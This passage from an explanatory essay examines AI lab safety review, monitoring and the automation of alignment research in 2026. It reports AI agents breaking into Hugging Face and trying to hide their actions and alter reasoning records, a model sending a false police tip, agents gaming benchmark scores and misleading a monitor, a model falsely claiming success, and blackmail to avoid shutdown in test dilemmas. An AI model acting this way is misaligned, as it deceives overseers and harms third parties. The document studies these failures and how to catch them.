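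That job is much smaller than checking the proof, because the statement and its definitions are usually much shorter. But it requires someone who knows the subject well enough to notice that a definition is slightly off. Chandra and colleagues cite a written guide to the percolation formalization, and a guide like this can help a reader do that.

Programmers can prove facts about software in the same way, and they face the same difficulty. If the specification of a sorting program requires only that its output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Many of the questions that safety reviewers ask, such as whether a model will be honest with users in untested situations, have no accepted formal statement to prove.

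## Have AI labs cut the time and attention given to safety review?

The Financial Times reported that some testers of OpenAI's models had only days in 2025 for work that used to take months. In 2026 labs built models faster, but OpenAI and Anthropic also stopped or postponed training to work on safety. Nobody outside the labs can say whether a typical model now gets more review or less, because labs do not publish how many hours people spend reviewing each one. In the best-documented cases of thin review, the cause seems to have been competition or a misjudgment about a model rather than the volume of AI-made work.

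### How the pace has changed

In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers for *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*. On average, they said they used the company's model, Claude, in about 60% of their work and were about 50% more productive. They would not otherwise have done about 27% of the work they did with Claude. That 27% is extra output, which somebody may have to check, rather than saved time.

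Anthropic reports that by the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company thinks this almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain, and it does not reward people for lines of code. But reviewers still have to handle the extra code. At the same reading speed, an engineer who used to spend an hour a day on review would now need eight hours.

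Software now does some of that reading. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude writes about 90% of the code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and that the team says nobody keeps a complete mental model of it. One pull request went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, which people could hardly have managed. But Claude Code is a commercial product, and the staff who run Anthropic's safety evaluations may work quite differently.

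METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most careful outside estimate of the pace. METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

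METR relied mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. It estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, a guess also reported in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). If the pace did double, that guess implies that without AI, Anthropic would have moved only about 1.2 times as fast as before.

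METR measured progress in what models can do, so its estimate does not show how much review the models got. But if the pace of progress has doubled, a lab that reviews its models every three months now has twice as much change to examine each time.

Google DeepMind has given mixed accounts of its pace. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The following month its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The 88% figure doesn't measure review, because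 the person who steers a change may be the only one who looks at it, and people may have reviewed the other 12% afterward.

Google's releases certainly came faster. It released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18, as Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, recounts, or one every 12 days on average. A result called Little's law gives the number of reviews under way at any time:

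*L* = *λ* × *W*,

where *λ* is the rate at which models arrive for review and *W* is how long each review takes. If each review takes four weeks, a lab with a new model every 12 days has about 2.3 reviews in progress on average. With a new model every three months, it has about 0.3. To give every model the same attention at the faster rate, the lab would need about 7.5 times as many reviewers. The real increase is probably smaller, because closely related models can share many tests.

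However, release dates don't show how long anyone spent testing. Google may have been testing all four models for months. Even a published testing period would be limited evidence of how thorough the testing was, since "four weeks of testing" could mean two people or fifty, working on either the final model or an early version.

### Days instead of months

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups just days to test its latest models, compared with several months for earlier ones. GPT-4, released in 2023, was tested for about six months. One person who tested it told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities were found only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it tested models thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

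How far automation can make up for lost time depends on how much faster it finds problems. Suppose testers take an average of *τ* days to find a particular dangerous ability, and are equally likely to find it on any day until they do. The chance that they find it within *T* days is

*P* = 1 − e^(−*T*/*τ*).

If *τ* is 60 days, six months of testing has a 95% chance of success and one week has an 11% chance. Making the search ten times as fast through automation would raise the one-week chance to 69%. To match six months of testing, the search would have to be about 26 times as fast. That speedup is plausible for a known danger with a ready-made test, because software can run thousands of trials overnight. It is much less plausible for a problem that nobody has thought to look for, such as the failures that OpenAI's staff noticed only after they started using a model built for long tasks.

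METR also described its evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model that spring as done in a relatively short time, with only simple agent software around the model. It expected that more effort would have drawn out better performance. An evaluation with these limits can show that a model is able to do something, but it provides weaker evidence that a model is unable to.

The people who spoke to the Financial Times blamed competition. AI-driven throughput is a less likely cause, because coding agents were only starting to spread in April 2025. That month, OpenAI also revised its Preparedness Framework so that it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must announce any such change and judge that the overall risk of severe harm would not meaningfully rise.

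The newspaper relied on unnamed sources, and OpenAI disputed that shorter testing meant worse testing. Neither published how many hours testers spent on each model. The account is credible evidence that some testers had much less time, but it covers one company at one moment and cannot establish a trend across labs.

### When a model helps to test itself

In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (a report on the model's abilities and safety tests), Anthropic disclosed that staff under time pressure had used the model extensively to debug the software for the model's own evaluations, analyze the results and fix problems. Anthropic noted that a misaligned model could use such access to influence the tests meant to measure it, but did not consider this a significant risk with Opus 4.6.

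Anthropic's staff may have done a better job with the model's help than they would have in the same time without it, but they also became less independent of the model they were testing. A bug in a test can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is, and a tired engineer may accept a plausible fix without working out whether it raises or lowers the score. The disclosure does not establish why staff were short of time. Possible reasons include a release schedule set with competitors in mind and the number of evaluations they had to run.

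Models were also becoming too capable for some of the tests, a problem that more time would not have solved. When nearly every model gets close to full marks, a test cannot show whether a new one has crossed a dangerous threshold. In November 2025 the researcher Hjalmar Wijk pointed out that, by Anthropic's own account, all its tests of AI research ability were close to this point for Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic also reported speed-up estimates from staff who used the model heavily, with a median of two times and a mean above three. Wijk suspected that these estimates were inflated, but thought Anthropic had offered very little evidence to rule out a dramatic acceleration.

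Anthropic again relied on a staff survey when it argued in its February 2026 Risk Report that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR's May 2026 review found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. The survey had too few respondents and its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". The report also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

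METR considered Anthropic's evidence inadequate but still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because METR's own tests had since given no sign that the model could automate research in key fields. In ordinary code review, a change that was correct but poorly justified would pass every later test, and nobody would look at it again. METR found the weaknesses because it examined Anthropic's argument as well as the conclusion.

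METR's summary does not link the miscounted survey answer to a deadline. People make this kind of mistake when they hurry, but also when they have plenty of time.

### Outside reviews that arrive late

METR's reviews of Anthropic's work have been detailed, but they came out weeks or months after the documents they assessed.

| Document that METR reviewed | Review published | Delay |
|---|---|---|
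| Sabotage Risk Report for Opus 4.6, February 11, 2026 | March 12 | About four weeks |
| Section on automated research, February 2026 Risk Report | May 8 | Over two months |
| Section on automated research, August 2026 Risk Report | November 5 | Over two months |

These are publication dates, so Anthropic may have had METR's comments earlier. It updated the sabotage report on March 3, before METR's review came out. Some of the delay also comes from agreeing on what to redact. But the third review covered Anthropic's models as of July 15 and was published nearly four months later. If Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as before, a four-month-old review is about as outdated as an eight-month-old one used to be.

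In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low but thought the models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had said publicly in August that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the report, and METR calculated from the figures there that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold acceleration. Only a reviewer with access to the private version could have noticed how close the company was to the threshold.

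METR's access to AI labs has improved in some ways. It briefly tested a finished model in 2025, and in 2026 its staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic. However, they were studying the pace of research and did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Anthropic also blacked out most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers move faster.

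That explanation is partly commercial and partly about safety, because a company that thinks AI is advancing too quickly would also worry about faster rivals. Competition therefore limits how far anyone else can check METR's conclusions. METR could at least disclose that the redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, so readers know how much they are taking on trust.

### Misconduct that went unnoticed

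AI agents produce logs of their actions and reasoning, and reading those logs is a form of safety review. Labs were slow to notice or report several cases of misconduct in 2026. In July an Anthropic model sent a false tip to a police website, and the company took about two months to detect and report it, Fortune reported in October. Australia's government did not learn of a June breach by an OpenAI agent until September, according to Information Age, though OpenAI may have noticed the breach earlier.

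OpenAI's agents had passed notes to one another for months before some of them broke into Hugging Face in July, according to Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*. This is stronger evidence of weak log review than the false tip is, because the reviewers had many more chances to see it. Suppose people read one log in a thousand, chosen at random. They have a 0.1% chance of reading the single log that contains a false tip. If misconduct appears in *n* logs, the chance that they read at least one of them is

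1 − 0.999^*n*,

which passes 50% at about 700 logs. A lab with thousands of agents therefore cannot expect people to catch a rare event by sampling, however carefully they read. It needs software that looks at everything.

That software was not running on the OpenAI model behind the break-in. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Gioino reports that when Anthropic's models broke into three companies' systems during tests, they also lacked the monitoring that Anthropic uses on public versions. Evaluators have a good reason to switch off safeguards that make a model refuse, since they want to know what it can do, but that reason doesn't apply to monitoring.

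The break-in at Hugging Face is poor evidence that AI output overwhelmed the reviewers. OpenAI seems to have decided in advance that this model did not need close watching, and a lab with plenty of reviewers could have made the same decision. Throughput may have mattered indirectly, if the company saved its monitoring for other models because monitoring was costly, but Pachocki did not give that as the reason.

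Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters in September 2026 that models inside labs "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing". He thought, based on the year's incidents, that the tests labs publish before a release might not represent how the labs had used the model. Even a thorough pre-release review can therefore miss much of the risk, because a lab's staff use a model before the public does.

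Chan also called the AI tools that investigators used to examine the agents' records "super, super unreliable". If he is right, labs will struggle to review the logs, because there are too many for people to read and the software is not yet good enough to replace them. His colleague Sam Manning added that the agents in the Hugging Face case had tried to hide what they had done and alter the records of their reasoning. Reviewers of ordinary code seldom have to consider whether the author is hiding something.

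OpenAI has since introduced a monitoring system that examines every token a model processes and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, Constantin writes. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost, and OpenAI now requires it for all reinforcement learning on its most capable models. Because this checking grows with the work, it avoids the queue that builds up when the number of human readers stays the same. Someone still has to investigate the alerts, and OpenAI has not published how many there are or how many are false.

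### Pauses and delays in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back training in the second half of 2026.

| Period | What the company held back | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI: about two weeks of reinforcement learning, and its largest planned run | The Hugging Face break-in, and early signs that a coming model might have critical cyberattack abilities |
| September 20 to October 1 | OpenAI: training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access |
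| November to January or later | Anthropic: the first training stage of its next model | A higher standard for security and alignment |

Incidents prompted both of OpenAI's pauses, but the first also followed from a review that worked as intended. In its August statement, OpenAI had only preliminary evidence that its new model, Astra, might reach the company's critical threshold for cyberattacks. After further tests, it concluded by September 1 that Astra did, as it announced in *Path to Astra*. No earlier OpenAI model had received that rating, which requires stronger safeguards. In late September the company also dropped a planned release, according to the Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026).

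These decisions are evidence against the view that commercial pressure always overrides safety. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an analysis on the site ai-today.org, OpenAI says that its pause in training and evaluation hurt its competitive position and that a lab that holds back alone can fall behind. OpenAI has an interest in making the sacrifice sound large, but it did stop work while its rivals continued. However, both pauses came after a model had got out of its test environment. They show that OpenAI responds to visible failures, as Amazon did after its outages, but provide little evidence of how it reviews a model when nothing has gone wrong.

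In November 2026 OpenAI described more permanent changes. OpenAI says it now trains its most capable models without live internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The alert that leads to the order may take half an hour, so detection is likely to take far longer than stopping. OpenAI also requires one review before staff begin to use a research model and another before the public gets it. The first review addresses Chan's complaint about models inside labs. OpenAI has not said how long the reviews last or how often reviewers send a model back, so outsiders cannot yet tell how rigorous the reviews are.

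Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on November 30 that the company had postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. He said no incident had led to the decision, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). He called six weeks very substantial in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

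The same day, a commenter on StanislavKrym's (2026) forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* questioned the delay, asking whether Anthropic might have finished training one set of models and moved its computers to the next stage of work on them. Nobody outside the company can rule this out without knowing its original schedule. Another commenter replied that Anthropic was also taking other costly steps, which would be odd if it were acting only for show.

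The largest of these steps was to move staff. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had reassigned dozens of technical employees in recent months, mainly from the teams that build and run its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. This is the best evidence that any lab has increased the number of people available to check its models. But alignment and security staff also build things, and Anthropic did not say how many of them would spend their time on review.

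*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, argues that labs need to "slow down enough to navigate it safely" as AI overtakes people in one field after another. On this account, AI-driven speed led Anthropic to put more effort into safety, the opposite of what the law of stretched systems would predict. Outside pressure may also have contributed. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in the preceding months, and more than 100 people had protested outside its offices on the day its shares began trading. Investors do not seem to have minded the delay, since the shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, although a newly listed company's share price can jump for many reasons.

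The delay gives Anthropic more time to improve security and alignment before training starts, but it does not guarantee a longer review of the finished model. The company's other new measure is closer to a review period. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that after training a model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei has proposed 60 to 90 days for the industry. Fourteen days is enough to run automated tests and investigate the most obvious warnings, but METR's study of a single question at Anthropic took 77 days.

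## What follows for labs that rely on automated alignment research?

AI agents have outperformed human researchers on several alignment problems, at a cost of about $22 an hour in one experiment. In each case, software could score the answer. Many of the questions that determine whether a model is safe can't be scored that way. A lab that hands those questions to AI could accept convincing mistakes even if its reviewers work as carefully as before.

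### From superalignment to today's plans

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team under Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then, and gave the team four years to solve the main technical problems of controlling AI much smarter than people. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, then run a great many copies. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike moved to Anthropic.

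Interest in automating alignment research continued after the team ended. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote in *AI for AI safety* (2025) that it was a key focus of safety work at some labs. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced goals of an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028, though these were for AI research in general. At Anthropic, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, including Leike, wrote in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026) that a shortage of human researchers was holding alignment back. They concluded that automation was "already practical" for problems with a measurable outcome.

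*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a critique by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, describes where such plans could lead. In its outline, people first confirm that an AI agent is not scheming, which means covertly pursuing a hidden objective. The agent then helps to align a more capable successor and to estimate the chance that the successor is scheming. If the estimate is low enough, the lab deploys the successor, and the successor helps to assess the next model. People do less of the research with each generation, until almost all their work is checking and their role resembles that of a funding body judging the results of a grant.

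### A research problem with a score

Wen and colleagues gave nine agents, each running on Claude Opus 4.6, a problem that stands in for people supervising AI smarter than themselves. A small, weak model labels training examples and gets many of them wrong. The agents had to find a way to train a larger model on these labels so that it performed as well as if it had learned from correct ones. The score was the "performance gap recovered",

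*PGR* = (*a* − *w*) / (*s* − *w*),

where *w* is the weak model's accuracy, *s* is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels, and *a* is its accuracy with the method under test. If *w* is 60% and *s* is 80%, a method that gets the strong model to 70% scores 0.5.

The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000.

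The comparison favored the agents. The people tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and started with the people's code. Two people working eight hours a day for a week put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. The agents could also submit answers for scoring an unlimited number of times. Still, $18,000 is little for a lab to pay for a result like this, if it holds up elsewhere.

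The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem, and the researchers had predicted none of them:

- On math problems, an agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it did not need the weak model's labels.
- On coding problems, agents wrote tests and ran the code to see whether it worked.
- Some agents trained with many random seeds (settings that change the result by luck), kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next one.
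- Some extracted correct answers from the scoring system by changing one prediction, leaving the rest alone and seeing whether the score rose.

Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely tight, at around ten across hundreds of hours of work. On math and coding, methods that exploited patterns in the data also did well on the different, often harder questions that the researchers had set aside, so fresh questions did not always expose the tricks. Wen and colleagues therefore let the agents develop methods only on the chat task, then tried two of those methods on math and coding. The best one worked on both, and the other worked on math but failed on coding.

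The researchers also took a method that had scored 0.78 and tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a point, which could have been noise. They suspected they had set it up badly, not that the method couldn't work. Turning a promising score into a useful technique still took human effort, and in this case it failed.

### Ten more alignment failures

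A follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), used stronger safeguards against gaming. It covered ten known problems, including deception, bias, and sycophancy (caving in to a user's mistaken belief). Two of its three authors had worked on the first experiment, so it was not an independent replication.

For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for ways to retrain a small open model. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The agents saw their scores on three to five benchmarks but never the test questions, and they did not know that another benchmark existed. They had to describe each method in a short paper before seeing its result, and an AI monitor compared the paper with the code. The researchers rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general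 abilities.

They also combined the benchmark results with a geometric mean. If a method closes half the gap to a perfect score on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, the ordinary average is 33% but the geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore gains nothing by neglecting one test to do well on the others.

For all ten problems, the agents' top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The methods the researchers selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and reduced bad behavior in nearly all of the simulated conversations. When agents worked on only one benchmark, their gains did not carry over, so the variety of tests seems to have mattered.

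Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems the researchers had addressed, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. If the scores of 150 equally good methods differed only by normally distributed noise, the highest would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. The hidden benchmark is a better guide because the agents could not keep trying until they got a lucky score on it.

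The researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. In ten, it built training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in eight it tried to mislead the monitor (some attempts did more than one of these). Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its problem. Claude Opus 4.8 classified which suspicious cases were cheating, so the count includes only what the model could recognize in its own work.

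In a final trial, which came closer to what labs plan to do, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the best version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten problems, compared with 72% for the model that Anthropic released. The agent had been trying to raise this same audit score, so the 65% may overstate how well the model would behave elsewhere.

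### When a fast test misleads

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found in *Teaching Claude Why* that a model can improve greatly on a test without becoming much safer in general. They were trying to stop Claude models from doing harm in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. On a test of three such scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time.

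Training the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas cut the rate only to 15%. Examples that also included good ethical reasoning cut it to about 3%, and a larger set of those cut it to about 1%. A set one twenty-eighth as large, in which a user faced the dilemma and Claude gave advice, also brought the rate to about 1%.

The two datasets therefore looked equally good on the test. In separate automated audits, the model trained on the advice conversations behaved best, while training on dilemmas like those in the test had not reduced misbehavior. An automated researcher given only the test score would have had no reason to prefer the advice dataset, and might well have chosen the other one, because making more examples like the test is the obvious way to improve the score.

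Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, had the same weakness. Anthropic had trained it on dilemmas like these, and it almost never resorted to blackmail. But it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those in its training. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it.

In this case the better check was also automated, so it needed little expert time. A lab can therefore run such audits on its agents' best methods. It has to keep the agents from optimizing for the audits too, which gets harder if it reuses the same audits after every round.

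### Tasks that are hard to score

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (METR, 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found that models are getting better at both checkable and hard-to-score tasks. METR rates a task's difficulty by how long people take to finish it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review article, reports that in METR's original analysis, the length of tasks that leading models could complete doubled every four months. In the update, METR added much longer tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

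Progress is harder to establish where success is a matter of judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. The same report describes newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These results are hard to reconcile without knowing where METR set the bar. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

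These weaknesses matter because Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck in alignment research to move from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations. If they are right, labs will most need help with a task that models have only just begun to do passably. The models' rapid improvement over one year suggests they could become good enough, although Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

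### Four premises behind the concern

The argument that automation will weaken checking at AI labs has four premises: AI produces many more candidate results, many alignment claims have no easy and trustworthy check, the supply of expert attention is fixed in the short run, and labs come to plan their schedules around the faster pace.

There is good evidence that AI multiplies results. Chen and colleagues' agents made 1,601 attempts. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people tried to speed up a training script with help from one of two Claude models, assigned at random. Those with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight.

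Both results come from short experiments with clear scores, and real work may speed up much less. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared task lengths projected from benchmark scores with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the projections were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Chen and colleagues also expect some serious failures to appear only when a model works for days, so testing a fix could take many long runs. The danger would then be that alignment research lags behind the models, rather than that it produces results faster than reviewers can check them.

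Trustworthy checks exist for only some claims. A lab can easily confirm that a training method reduces sycophancy on five benchmarks, but it can't confirm in the same way that a model won't deceive its developers when it has a real chance to gain power, because creating that chance would be dangerous. A lab might still be able to support a broad claim by testing the many narrow claims it rests on. The hidden benchmarks in Chen and colleagues' study support this idea, but Kutasov and colleagues' dilemmas are a counterexample.

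Expert attention limits labs less than the number of attempts suggests. One person spending an hour on each of those 1,601 attempts would need 40 working weeks, but experts don't have to read them all if software can rank them reliably. Wen and colleagues found that understanding and verifying the agents' solutions took far less time than inventing them would have. Labs can also move staff into safety work, as Anthropic did in 2026. But Wen and colleagues expect that agents rewarded only for outcomes will eventually produce ideas that are hard to verify. Each winning idea would then need more expert time, even if the number of winners stayed the same.

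The evidence is weakest for the claim that schedules adjust to the faster pace. OpenAI's goals for automated research have public dates, but they are not deadlines for finishing safety work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR's study of Anthropic as a sign that, if one naively extends the trend, AI could be improving itself without people in less than a year. A lab that expects this, or fears that a rival will get there first, has a strong motive to plan for quick answers. But OpenAI and Anthropic both held back training in 2026. Staff at the bank that Oliva and Sterman studied gradually came to accept a faster pace as normal, so the same could happen at a lab without anyone choosing it.

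### More candidates, more false findings

Suppose agents produce 1,000 candidate findings, of which 10% are true, and a review accepts 90% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones. The lab ends up with 90 true findings and 90 false ones. If the extra volume lowers the true share to 1%, the same review accepts 9 true findings and 99 false ones. In general, the share of accepted findings that are true is

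*π* × *s* / (*π* × *s* + (1 − *π*) × *f*),

where *π* is the share of candidates that are true, *s* is the share of true ones the review accepts, and *f* is the share of false ones it accepts.

| Per 1,000 candidates | True findings accepted | False findings accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 10% true, one review | 90 | 90 |
| 1% true, one review | 9 | 99 |
| 1% true, hurried review that accepts 20% of false ones | 9 | 198 |
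| 1% true, two independent reviews | 8 | 10 |
| 1% true, second review accepts half of the false ones that passed the first | 8 | 50 |
| 30% true, one review | 270 | 70 |

The drop from half true to about 8% true can happen even when reviewers are careful. When testing an idea took weeks, researchers discarded most of the weak ones first. If an agent can test an idea for a few dollars, a lab has less reason to be selective, and the share of tested ideas that are true may fall.

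The share of claims that are true could also rise, because an agent that learns what works may propose better ideas than a person would. In Chen and colleagues' study, the agents read one another's results and built on them. On one problem they did worse without that shared record, though this is weak evidence because it comes from a single run. The published experiments cannot settle the question, because they ranked methods by score and did not establish what share of all the agents' claims were true.

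Labs can afford a second check when an experiment can show whether a finding is correct. If replicating a finding takes 40 hours of an agent's time at Wen and colleagues' rate of $22 an hour, replicating all 180 findings in the first row would cost about $158,000, probably less than a lab spends on one senior researcher in a year. But if the replicating agent makes the same mistakes as the first agent, the fifth row is closer to the truth than the fourth.

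### Carlsmith and the critics

In an April 2025 talk at Anthropic, Carlsmith said that whether people can safely automate alignment research is "basically the key question for solving alignment" (*Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*). In the longer essay behind the talk, *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), he argues that some kinds of alignment research are much easier to evaluate than others. He is especially optimistic about work that people can check with experiments, formal methods or both. Labs could do a huge amount of that work first, then use the results to help automate the rest, including conceptual questions that no experiment can yet answer.

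In a LessWrong comment on the essay, a reader objected that this may always favor capability over safety. Developers can ultimately judge how capable AI is by objective measures such as revenue, but they can judge alignment only by human opinion, which may be wrong. They can also try again after a failed attempt to make AI more capable, but may not be able to after an alignment failure. If the commenter is right, automation could widen the gap between capability and safety even if it speeds up research on both.

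Bowkis and colleagues expect even agents with no intent to deceive to produce plausible but wrong research. When people train a model on their approval, it learns to avoid the errors they notice, so the errors that remain are mostly ones they miss. AI may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might store a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model that it is being tested. Models already misreport their work on impossible coding tasks, where GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of cases.

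They also worry about how people combine results. Suppose a lab starts with even odds that a model is scheming. It has ten papers, each of which is certain to be reassuring if the model is honest and has a one-in-three chance of being reassuring if the model is scheming. If all ten are reassuring and independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 1 in 59,000. Now suppose all ten rest on the same theory of how models behave. The theory has a 10% chance of being wrong, and if it is wrong, all ten papers will be reassuring whether or not the model is scheming. The chance of scheming is then about 9%. A reviewer who checked the papers one at a time would not find this shared weakness, because each paper could be sound given its assumptions.

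In most sciences, later work corrects such mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the aether, a substance that 19th-century physicists believed carried light waves until experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity forced them to give it up. In alignment, however, a lab could deploy a dangerous model before anyone found the error.

This argument is strong for future models but weaker for current ones. Bowkis and colleagues accept that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, and labs have been able to learn from the failures of 2026 because none was catastrophic. The disagreement is largely over how capable a model must be before labs can no longer safely learn by trial and error. The critics also give reasons to expect that reviewers will miss more errors in research done by AI than in research done by humans, but no measurements.

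*Preparing for Automated Alignment* warns that handing research to AI might seem fine at first and make people complacent, just as mistakes start to matter more. In experiments on automation, people who monitored systems that usually worked also tended to become complacent.

Supporters of automation would use much of the new labor for checking. Chen and colleagues propose that AI turn a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test, predict rare failures before training, and look for better ways to catch sabotage by other AIs. Wen and colleagues point out that agents record every failed attempt, while human researchers seldom publish theirs. A reviewer who knows that a method succeeded once in 200 tries will judge it differently from one who sees only the success.

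The critics want some of the same things. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one group use AI to hide errors in a set of research papers while another group uses AI to find them. They also suggest that agents condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people could examine properly. Nobody yet knows whether AI can do this well for questions that are hard to score, and METR's results on designing evaluations are a reason for doubt.

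### How far the comparison with other reviews goes

Automated alignment research resembles code review when a method either passes or fails a benchmark. In both, work can pass the automated tests without serving their purpose. But developers at the company that doubled its output could undo a bad change once it caused trouble. A lab might not discover that a finding about a model's honesty was mistaken until the model was in a position to do serious harm.

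The conceptual part is more like scientific peer review, where experts judge arguments and can no longer take good writing as a sign of careful work. Labs have an advantage over journals because they own the code, data and logs and can rerun any experiment, which an unpaid referee usually cannot do. Whether labs use this advantage depends on how much time and computing they set aside for reruns.

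Financial audit is the closest match for an overall safety assessment. In both, people draw a conclusion about the whole from samples, and whoever pays for the work wants that conclusion to be favorable. Patent examination is a less exact match, but it shows that skilled people with less time can approve more work of doubtful quality without meaning to.

The most important difference is that the AI producing the research may also be the subject of the safety question. Audit has a milder version of this problem. A company's managers prepare the accounts that auditors use to judge them, but the auditors are other people with their own reputations to protect. In Chen and colleagues' main experiments, Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the methods, approved the code and reviewed suspected cheating. The models being repaired were small and unrelated to Opus 4.8, so little was at stake. If a lab used the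 same arrangement to assess Opus 4.8 or its successor, every stage would depend on the honesty of the model being assessed.

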